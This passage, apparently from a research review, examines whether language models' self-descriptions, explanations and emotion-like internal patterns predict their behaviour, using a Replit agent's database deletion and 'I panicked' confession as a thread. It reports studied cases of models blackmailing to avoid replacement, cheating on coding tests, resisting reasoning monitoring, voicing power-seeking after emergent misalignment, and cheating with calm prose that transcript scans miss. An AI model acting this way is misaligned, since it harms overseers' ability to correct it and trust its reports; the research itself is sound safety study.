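Some of those denials were true. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in these scenarios. Because their behaviour did not vary, Blandfort and Pawar could not calculate a correlation for them and left them out of that score. A model that says "I would never blackmail anyone" and never does so therefore gets no credit here. But models that did take the harmful action gave nearly the same answer, so a user could not have used it to tell which kind of model they had. The researchers also cannot rule out that the well-behaved models recognised the scenarios as tests.

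Larger models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the leading models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models' (margin of error −0.12 to 0.17). That range is too wide to rule out a modest improvement, and the models in the study reasoned only briefly. Where the leading models' self-reports did improve, their predictions about AI systems in general improved just as much.

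Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models about themselves by training each on a record of its own behaviour. All four became better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the gains did not carry over broadly to other tests. The training also changed how the models behaved, so a model could end up partly describing how it behaved before the training.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests more directly whether a model has *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. The study trained two small models on data about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Earlier experiments with this design gave mixed results, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites one in which models predicted themselves better than outsiders trained on the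 same facts did. These conflicting results concern fairly narrow predictions about single replies, so even a model that predicts those well may not know how it would act if offered an escape.

### Questionnaires about personality

A model's description of itself can be stable without being true. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models two questionnaires that psychologists use on people, one about broad traits such as agreeableness and the other about self-control. Post-training made the answers more consistent across repeated runs and made the traits correlate more as they do in humans, so the answers alone suggested an increasingly stable personality.

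The researchers then gave twelve post-trained models tasks adapted from psychology. In one, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry penalties. In another, it gives its view on a moral dilemma and then hears that the user disagrees. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, about what would be expected by chance.

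Comparing models with people is a slightly odd standard. If a model's claims to be agreeable reliably went with less sycophancy, those claims would fail this test but still be useful to anyone who knew the pattern. The small share of links that were significant counts more against the self-descriptions. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its links in the same direction as in people, and the study did not include reasoning models.

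Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable people. The models' questionnaire scores for agreeableness rose sharply, but their tendency to side with the user hardly changed. By contrast, Lu and colleagues found that a role can raise a model's rate of harmful answers from a few percent to most of them, but they chose roles that were likely to comply with their particular requests. "Agreeable" is vaguer, and it isn't obvious how an agreeable character should respond to a moral dilemma. An adopted character's self-description may therefore predict its behaviour well only in situations that suit the character.

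Human traits may be the wrong terms for describing chatbots. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this by writing 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five traits and passed the usual reliability checks. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary replies.

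Across models, the average correlation between self-description and human rating was 0.09. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, though with only 25 models even that might be chance. Human ratings were most reliable for caution, but the models' descriptions of their own caution correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. *AgentHabit* (2026) reports a similar weakness in everyday agent tasks, where the habit a model chose most often from a list was frequently not its most common one in practice.

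Models' answers about a specific act predict their behaviour better than their answers about a general trait, at least within one conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models what they intended to do in a task they were about to receive, in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up to *The Personality Illusion*. On three of the four tasks, covering risk, honesty and sycophancy, the models' stated intentions and attitudes correlated with their behaviour at an average of 0.40, about as well as people's intentions do. Scores on a broad personality questionnaire correlated with behaviour on the same tasks at no more than 0.07.

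For sycophancy, the link between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour broke down when the question and the task came in separate conversations. The model's earlier answer was no longer in its input, so it could not affect how the model did the task. When both came in the same conversation, the answer may therefore have helped cause the behaviour it seemed to predict.

On the fourth task, which measured stereotyped associations, the correlation was −0.59. The more firmly a model stated its intention to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting tended to be. This link held in separate conversations, apparently because training had fixed the behaviour. The statements were therefore informative, but a reader who took them at face value would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Models also differed widely, with Claude 4.5 Haiku scoring 0.75 over all four tasks and Claude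 3.7 Sonnet scoring −0.53.

A UK AI Security Institute study by Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested whether models' stated preferences match how they act. The researchers had five leading models rank 72 possible recipients of donations, then asked them in fresh conversations which recipient a user should give to. The models' advice closely matched their rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused to give donation advice more often when they had ranked the options low.

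The researchers then told the models that a correct answer to a reading question would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they "preferred" the recipient, two showed no clear difference, and one tended to be less accurate. On complex agentic tasks, the preferences made no detectable difference. The first result is unsurprising, because a preference between charities is nearly the same as advice about charities. The preferences had less effect the further the task was from the original question. A wish for freedom would have to influence much more distantly related behaviour to lead to an escape attempt.

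### Habits that a model can name

Models' self-descriptions match their behaviour better when researchers first give the models a distinctive habit, usually by *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices. When asked to describe its predisposition between two lotteries, one such model answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* quotes another model, trained on code with security holes, which wrote "The code I write is insecure". The researchers had trained the models to have these habits but not to describe them, and they call the ability to do so *behavioural self-awareness*.

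This is an exception to the pattern of generic answers, because someone who knew only how AI assistants usually behave would not have guessed that this one wrote insecure code.

It is less clear that the models are inspecting themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that the result requires access to the model's own internals, but a single change may instead produce both the habit and the description. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) gives this second explanation some support. It reports that training a very small add-on to the model produced the effect, and that steering the model with a single pattern of activity could reproduce it. A pattern that makes risky options more likely might also make the word "risky" more likely when the model is asked about itself, much as a bad mood can make a person both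 snap at people and describe the world as hopeless. If the habit and the words had separate causes, only a model that can inspect itself would describe the habit correctly.

The ability is also unreliable without special training, according to *Introspection Adapters* (2026). It is weakest for habits that appear only under narrow conditions, which are the ones an auditor would most want to know about. For example, a model might add a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes but write safe recipes for every other dish.

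Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, built a tool for such cases and tried it on seven versions of a Qwen model, each with a different implanted habit. One habit was the fish recipes, and another was switching to French whenever a rare marker appeared in the prompt. By default, the models did not report their habits. When asked whether anything about their replies was unusual, they tended to say that they were helpful and harmless.

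The tool works as follows:

1. The auditor runs the model on the data used to fine-tune it and on ordinary requests, and subtracts the average internal activity on the second set from that on the first. The difference serves as a pattern for the hidden habit.
2. The auditor trains a small add-on that keeps this pattern active while the model answers general questions about itself.
3. A further term in the training stops the model from performing the habit instead of describing it, for example by answering in French.

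All seven models reported their hidden habits with the add-on. An earlier tool, trained once and then applied to every model, ranged from near-perfect to useless depending on the model. When it failed, it nearly always made the model describe a habit it did not have.

The model practises on answers that begin with words like "Yes, one unusual thing is that I", and this opening might itself prompt an admission. When Marks and colleagues gave a model with no secret goal the start of a sentence about having one, it wrote about paperclips. But when Kutsyk and Zieliński replaced the pattern for the habit with a random one, the reports disappeared, so the leading words alone were not enough to produce a correct report.

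The tool needs access to the model's internals and its fine-tuning data, so a user in a chat window could not apply it. The researchers first find the relevant activity and then train the model to describe it, which is more like taking a measurement than asking a model a question and believing the answer. The untreated model, which is closer to what the public sees, gave no such description.

### Emergent misalignment

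Training a model in a narrow habit sometimes changes its behaviour much more broadly. For example, models trained to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm people. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, and the persona selection model explains it as a shift towards a malicious character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises another 2025 study, in which Betley and colleagues found that training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not have this effect.

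Researchers know how these models' behaviour was changed, so they can check whether the models' self-descriptions change with it. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either insecure code or wrong answers to trivia questions, and later retrained them on correct examples. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were and had the models rate themselves on scales such as good to evil.

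Self-ratings and harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 across the 15 versions. When offered a choice between harmless and harmful intentions, the original models never chose the harmful ones, while the versions trained on false trivia chose them 92% of the time. The questions were the same, so the training must account for the difference. The misaligned models also wrote about seeking power and deceiving people when asked an open-ended question about their goals in the absence of rules. That prompt resembles Roose's question about a shadow self, so the individual free-form answers are weaker evidence than the multiple-choice results.

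The results for retraining are less reassuring. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14. Because the models' self-descriptions had largely recovered while their behaviour had not, a developer who checked the retraining by asking the models would have stopped too early.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found cases in which a model's description of itself was completely at odds with its behaviour. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad material, then showed each version descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a misaligned one and asked which it resembled. They also asked each version 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that got at least one harmful answer.

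| Fine-tuning data | Identified with the misaligned AI | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme-sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The version trained on bad security advice was as harmful as any other, but it identified with the well-behaved AI every time. The insecure-code version was shown one of its own replies beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. It picked its own reply 97% of the time when that reply was harmless, but 14% of the time when it was harmful.

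The Qwen results largely agree with the GPT-4.1 results, in which models trained on insecure code rated themselves as more harmful. On graded scales like those in the GPT-4.1 study, the three Qwen versions that had identified with the good AI scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. The GPT-4.1 code models averaged 0.36. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from the form of the question, because a choice between two descriptions hid a change that a scale partly revealed.

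In both studies, "behaviour" means harmful text written in reply to a question. Neither study tested whether the models would pursue the power they wrote about if given tools.

### When a stated wish for freedom leads to action

*Consciousness Cluster* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 600 short examples in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings. The examples contained nothing about shutdown or autonomy, but afterwards the model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, said it wanted more independence, and objected to people monitoring its reasoning. Sydney became famous for expressing similar wishes, which in this experiment resulted from training a model to say something else about itself.

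The wishes had a small effect on the model's behaviour. When a simulated user asked it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes openly added clauses that limited the monitoring. Otherwise it kept helping, even with tasks it said conflicted with its preferences, and the researchers did not see it sabotage any. They note that they ran few tests of what the model did, so this is only modest evidence that such a model would be safe with more freedom.

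The researchers also told an ordinary GPT-4.1, with no extra training, to act as if it were conscious. Its stated preferences generally moved in the same directions as those of the model with extra training, but much further. The strongest language therefore came from the model that had only received an instruction, and that instruction would not affect the next user's conversation. How intensely a chatbot pleads for freedom is a poor guide to how deep or lasting the cause is.

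A model's statements about itself tend to match its behaviour when the same change in training has affected both. They also tend to match when the behaviour soon follows the statement in the same conversation, or when the behaviour is little more than another statement, such as advice about where to donate. They differ when post-training has taught the model a standard description of itself that doesn't fit how it behaves. A mismatch is harder for the model to predict and for the user to notice when the task is long or the behaviour is rarely triggered.

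If a chatbot says it wants to be free in a conversation nobody has repeated, the statement may deserve some extra weight when it answers a plain question that the model nearly always meets with a denial. Models usually flatter themselves, so an unflattering statement could be more credible, just as a court gives weight to a confession that harms the person making it. But researchers measured this flattering bias with plain questions. When a user asks for a dark secret, a confession becomes the cooperative reply.

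Nobody has measured how often models that spontaneously write about wanting freedom or feeling panic go on to attempt an escape, so it is unknown how well such statements predict an attempt. The studies that did find a link between words and behaviour relied on many answers, and usually compared the model with itself before training or with other models. To make a similar comparison for a single line, one could give the same conversation to several other chatbots. If they write much the same thing, the line is weak evidence about the original chatbot in particular.

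If a model starts writing such a line after an update, in reply to questions it used to answer with a dull denial, the developer has a reason to test what else the update changed. If more training removes the line, the developer should still repeat the tests, because the GPT-4.1 models stopped describing themselves as harmful well before they stopped giving harmful answers.

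## Experiments on models' explanations of their past actions

The quality of a model's explanation of a past action depends on what the model draws on to write it. "Why did you do that?" seems easier for a model to answer than "How often would you do that?" because the act has already happened and the record of it is usually still in the model's input.

### What a model has to go on

The most obvious source for a model's explanation of a past action is the visible record of messages, commands and results, which the user can generally read too. There may also be a reasoning trace from before the act, if the product has kept it. The model may also have some access to its own internal activity. While it writes its answer, it can use the activity it computed for the earlier text, including the text of the act. Another model reading the same log would compute different activity. Only this kind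 of access could make a model's account of its own behaviour more reliable than that of a careful reader of the log.

When a model names its secret choice in a game of twenty questions, it may not have made that choice earlier, even though its answer implies that it did. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a stricter version in which the model secretly chooses a number from 1 to 10. If we switch off the randomness until the final reply, the model is in the same state before that reply in every game, so it can't have already chosen 7 in one game and 3 in another. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice, or of a reason, as proof that it existed earlier.

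Models do sometimes plan their words in advance. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude, when completing a rhyming couplet, had settled on "rabbit" before starting the second line. When researchers removed that concept from its internal activity, it ended the line with "habit" instead. Claude could in principle have reported its earlier plan, but the researchers needed evidence from its internal activity to establish that the plan existed.

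*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether models notice a false account of what they just did. Fifteen models each picked the better of two replies and gave their reasons. Wu then calmly told them that they had preferred the other reply and asked what made it stronger. Nine models accepted the false account in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 dismissed one reply as "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised the same reply as focused and clear after being told it had preferred it.

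Some models were more likely to accept the false account when they hadn't written down their reasons. When Wu had the models give only their choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, although its actual choice was still in the record. Three other models also became significantly worse at rejecting it, while six still rejected it almost every time. So the Hacker News user who expected that a model given a false history would readily invent reasons was right about some models.

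Wu also described the choice correctly but pressed the model to change its mind. Among the 13 models with clean data, the median model did so 91.4% of the time. A preference between two chatbot replies is easier to give up than a fact about a database, but an agent may agree with a user's accusation even when the correct record is in its input.

### Reasoning before an act and accounts after it

An explanation of a model's behaviour is *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced that behaviour. A reasoning trace may have caused the model's action, because it was part of the model's input at the time, so researchers can test it by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. An explanation that a user requests afterwards cannot have caused the action, so researchers have to change the situation instead and see whether the model's behaviour changes in the way the explanation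 implies.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer. Anthropic's researchers found internal activity that matched the intermediate step Claude wrote down when working out the square root of 0.64. For the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

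*Project Ariadne* (2026) reports a similar failure in an agent. The researchers forced the agent to begin its reasoning from the premise that humans are not changing the climate. Its final answer was nearly identical to its original one, with a similarity score of 0.97, and they conclude that its written reasoning only justified an answer it would have given anyway. This is one case, and a model that recovers from a false premise that someone else planted is arguably behaving well. The result shows that the planted premise did not determine the answer, but it is weaker evidence about the reasoning the agent would have written by itself.

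For an investigator, a trace still has one clear advantage over a confession. The model wrote the trace before anyone knew about the damage or had accused it of anything, so it can't have tailored the trace to the damage or the accusation.

### Confabulation in people and in arithmetic

People also give false explanations sincerely. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly all the shoppers said no, often with a worried glance.

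In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things, such as a detergent. Memorising the relevant pairs raised the share of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. When asked why they had said "Tide", students replied that it was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could remember them.

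Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often don't observe the causes of their behaviour, and instead report what they judge to be a plausible cause. In one study, students read a passage from a novel with or without a description of a messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so an outsider could have guessed what the readers reported.

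On this theory, people's explanations are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. These experiments were not a fair sample of everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they admit that their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. Even in these experiments, some explanations may have been true. If the cue raised the frequency of an answer from 10% to 20%, about half the students who gave it would have done so anyway, and they may have been right to give a reason such as their mothers' use of Tide.

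A language model has learned from an enormous number of human explanations, so it should be good at giving plausible explanations for its own actions. Anthropic's researchers found a simple example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

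Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but had to learn to do addition without such guidance. If so, its explanations need not match how it adds. The model had no apparent motive to mislead anyone about carrying the 1, so a false explanation is not in itself a sign that a model is hiding something. Anthropic's technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, but the computation it found clearly differed from the schoolbook method.

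Some critics reject such explanations in general. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that an explanation is an output like any other. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. They would treat explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate. An explanation is indeed an output like any other, but it can still carry information about what caused an earlier output, and researchers can measure whether it does.

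### Six models and a seventeen-year-old's exam answer

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) looked at how models explain themselves when they learn the right answer. Six models had to match three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness with the students who wrote them, who were 17, 28 and 45. The youngest wrote formally, beginning "Happiness is a concept that has numerous interpretations depending on the person." The oldest wrote about wanting season tickets for ice hockey.

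Three of the models did no better than guessing. Without any hints, DeepSeek V4 attributed the seventeen-year-old's answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 sessions. Overall, 23% of its matches were right, while its average stated confidence was 88%. Claude Fable 5 identified the seventeen-year-old in 33 of 36 sessions.

In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its choices. A keyword search found language blaming the text or the set-up in only four sessions. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. It used a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" in 68 of its 114 explanations, more often than any other model, and opened 108 of them by thanking the user. It was also the model that most often took a formal style for an adult's.

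Lee asked for an explanation after correct sessions too, when there was no error to blame on anyone, so four in 603 understates how often models that were wrong blamed something else. DeepSeek V4 made the most errors and therefore had the most mistakes to acknowledge. But errors alone don't explain its language, because GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate and used the word in only two of 114 explanations. The amount of self-criticism seems to depend largely on each model's style.

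More importantly, the study doesn't show that DeepSeek V4's explanation was false. The model may well have relied on a stereotype about formal writing. Lee could have tested this by rewriting the seventeen-year-old's answer in a casual style and seeing whether the model then attributed it to the youngest writer. But once DeepSeek V4 knew that a teenager had written the formal answer, it could have guessed the explanation without access to its own workings, as anyone else could have.

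Lee tried telling the models beforehand to consider that writers may adapt to their audience. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% but did not detectably help DeepSeek V4. This doesn't show that DeepSeek V4 would have ignored its own diagnosis, because each session started afresh and Lee never gave it a second attempt after it gave its explanation. The study also used only three texts on one topic, counted keywords rather than having people judge the explanations, and had no human guesses for comparison.

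The models almost never made excuses, which is still informative because they had a fair one. Lee deliberately used texts that ran against the stereotype, so the models could have said, with some truth, that the text was misleading. When an agent blames itself for a deletion, that is therefore weak evidence that nothing else was at fault. At Replit, for instance, development and live data shared a database.

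A model can also succeed at a task but explain its success incorrectly. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models tune a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. They often improved the result but gave the wrong reason for the improvement. When they tuned the settings for training another model, they more often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. Chacón Sartori attributes this difference to how much of the mechanism the models could observe, but the study used only two kinds of task, so the difference could have other causes. The models were explaining how a system worked rather than why they had acted, though an agent's apology can include both kinds of explanation, as Gemini CLI's did.

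### Explanations that help to predict behaviour

The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that if an explanation names a model's real criteria, it should help somebody predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, as follows:

1. A model reads a short description, for example of a patient who may have heart disease, and gives a yes-or-no answer with an explanation.
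2. The researchers take another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first answer and the new case, and predicts how the first model will answer. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, and the researchers check the predictions.

They score the explanations by *normalized simulatability gain*:

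gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the most that predictions could have improved. A gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative number means they made predictions worse.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. In 1,000 cases, they would make 275 errors without the explanations and about 180 with them, so the explanations removed about 35% of the errors. Across the 18 models, this gain ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for a small Gemma model. Among the smaller models, larger ones tended to do better, but there was no clear trend among the leading models.

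A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if it had nothing to do with the model's real criteria. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped the predictor more in all five families tested, with gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger. The Gemma models had the smallest advantage, but they don't write reasoning traces, so private access to a trace can't explain their advantage. These results are good evidence that models have some privileged access to their own decisions.

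The advantage is small, though. It was largest in the GPT-5 family, where the models' own explanations gave a gain of 35.9% and other models' explanations gave 31.7%. Explanations from models that had not made the decision therefore provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Some of the benefit also came from correcting a common error by the predictors, which too often predicted that a small change in the case would change the answer. The two strongest predictors made this error less often, and explanations improved their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

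About 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although the principle implied that it would drive straight on again.

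Explanations were least useful on these dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes. Some models' explanations of their moral choices made predictions worse.

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to tests that change a model's input, because models can give different answers to the same question and react to trivial changes in wording. Mayne and colleagues avoided odd wording by using real cases. They also estimated the effect of random variation in answers for two models, and found that it accounted for only about a third of Qwen 3 32B's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma 3 27B's.

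### Why models can explain a decision but not predict their habits

These results may not conflict with *Strangers to Themselves*, in which models' predictions about themselves barely matched their behaviour, because the two studies set different tasks. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to estimate how frequently they would do something, often under pressure and sometimes over many turns. Mayne and colleagues gave predictors a model's actual answer, the model's explanation of it and a very similar case. The main comparisons also differed. The gain measures how much better a model's explanation is than no explanation, and it can be large even when that explanation is only slightly better than an outsider's. In both studies, outsiders could supply most of the useful information.

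The poor result on moral dilemmas also fits, since GPT-5.2 cited a principle about active measures much as Blandfort and Pawar's models stated policies when asked about misconduct. Models' self-descriptions seem least accurate where training has given them a respectable answer.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions to test whether models' explanations mention the insertions that change their answers. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the word "secretly" is added before "stays late", the model may decide that Jordan wants to take the credit, and a faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy. For two small models, the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation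 mentioned it was near zero.

One of the two was Qwen3-8B, whose explanations had a gain of 29% in Mayne and colleagues' study. The measures differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Nisbett and Wilson's theory would predict this pattern. A model that names a patient's chest pain as the reason for a diagnosis will often be right, because chest pain is a noticeable and plausible reason. A stray word is a less obvious reason, and the model leaves it out even when it changed its answer.

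Cheah and colleagues then rewarded the models for mentioning an insertion when, and only when, it had changed their answer. The correlation rose to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a kind of question not included in the training. A model trained only to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed its answer learned to identify the influence but still left it out of its explanations. The skill of mentioning influences also carried over poorly from random words to a user's hints about the answer, so a developer could not assume that such training would make an agent honest about a deleted database.

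### What this means for "I panicked"

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations in favourable conditions. The model had just made a simple judgment, the relevant facts were in a short description, and it had no obvious incentive to mislead. They also varied whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first, so some of the explanations were not after-the-fact accounts. Replit's agent, by contrast, wrote "I panicked" about a rare act during a long project, to a user who had just accused it. None of these studies measured how accurate explanations are in such conditions, and there is little reason to expect them to be more accurate than in the favourable conditions Mayne and colleagues tested.

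Panic is the part of its account that the agent would have needed some internal access to know about, and any human reader would find it plausible. If the real influence was something duller, such as the freeze instruction being far back in the input, the agent would probably not have mentioned it.

The agent may also have deleted the data by chance. Suppose it had a 2% chance of choosing the destructive command at that moment. In about 49 of 50 reruns from the same state, it would have done something else. Nothing about that state, including panic, can explain why this run went wrong when the others would not have. Panic could still explain why the chance was 2% rather than one in a million. Shkolnikov makes a similar point about lies, which is that a random draw can produce a false answer even when the model gives the true one a much higher probability.

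Rerunning the session with empty and normal query results would test for panic, and the same reruns could be used to score the confession as Mayne and colleagues scored explanations. Predictors would forecast what the agent does in each rerun without the confession, with it, and then with an explanation that a different model wrote from the same log. If the agent's own explanation led to better predictions than the other model's, the agent would have contributed something that was not in the log. That advantage was small in the published study, so Replit would probably need thousands of runs to detect it. A user who just wants to know what went wrong may do nearly as well by giving the log to another model and leaving out the accusation.

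An explanation deserves more attention when it names a cause that nobody would have guessed and that the user can check. If an agent writes that it reset the database because it was following a comment in an old file, the user can delete the comment and rerun the task on a copy of the database.

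## Measurements of what lies behind a model's words about its feelings

Even a complete log could not confirm that Replit's agent "panicked", because a log records commands, not internal states. Researchers who can read a model's internal activity have a better chance. They can look for a pattern that has some of the effects panic has in people, then test whether the model's words depend on it.

### How Anthropic found patterns for 171 emotions

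Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such patterns in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion.
2. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity at each layer. They averaged this from the fiftieth token of each story onwards, since the emotion should be apparent by then.
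3. They averaged the activity over all the stories about one emotion and subtracted the average across the different emotions.
4. They removed the main ways in which activity varies in emotionally neutral text, because these sometimes affected the measurements.

The result for each emotion is a list of numbers called an *emotion vector*. As with the Assistant Axis, researchers can measure how strongly the vector is present at any token, or use it to steer the model.

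A vector made this way might detect only emotional vocabulary. To check, the researchers wrote messages in which a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector became less active. The vectors also affect the model's choices. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its preference for that activity by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. Steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

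The researchers found that one of these vectors, "afraid", directly raises the likelihood of the token "panic" more than that of any other token. So Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains a pattern that responds to danger and makes the model more likely to produce that word.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term *functional emotions* for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion, and that depend on internal representations like these. Their account of where these patterns come from is close to the persona selection model. They stress that functional emotions do not show that the model feels anything.

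The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current passage, whoever it belongs to. When Claude writes a story, for example, they follow the character's emotions. The researchers found no activity that continuously represents the Assistant's own mood, although the model can use the activity it computed for earlier text. Measuring the vectors in Replit's agent while it wrote its apology would therefore have shown mostly the apology's emotional tone. Evidence of panic would have to come from measurements taken just before the agent ran the command.

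### Cheating with and without outbursts

Anthropic's study summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a test in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex reads that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The "desperate" vector was active while the model read other people's desperate emails, and again while it reasoned about its own deadline and decided on blackmail.

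An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does. Steering the snapshot towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report a high of 72% and a low of 0%.

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* offers some support from a similar experiment on another company's model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, which chose blackmail in about two-thirds of runs on the same prompt. Steering the model along a "desperate versus calm" direction could make blackmail more or less frequent, but the internal signal of the decision itself was a poor way to control the model. Steering experiments are useful because a pattern that predicts an action does not necessarily control it.

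In Anthropic's experiments, more distress did not always lead to more blackmail. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had become less hesitant.

The researchers also gave the model coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the shortcut passed. Cheating became more common when the researchers steered the model towards "desperate"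 and less common when they steered it towards "calm".

The most important result for reading transcripts is that the model could cheat more without any visible sign of emotion in its writing. When the researchers reduced "calm", it cheated more and the text was full of outbursts, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" When they increased "desperate", cheating rose by just as much, but in some cases the reasoning was composed and methodical.

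A company that scanned its agents' transcripts for capital letters and expressions of alarm would catch many of the runs with reduced "calm" but miss those with composed text, even though agents cheat equally often in both. Calm prose is therefore weak evidence that nothing like desperation is affecting an agent's behavior.

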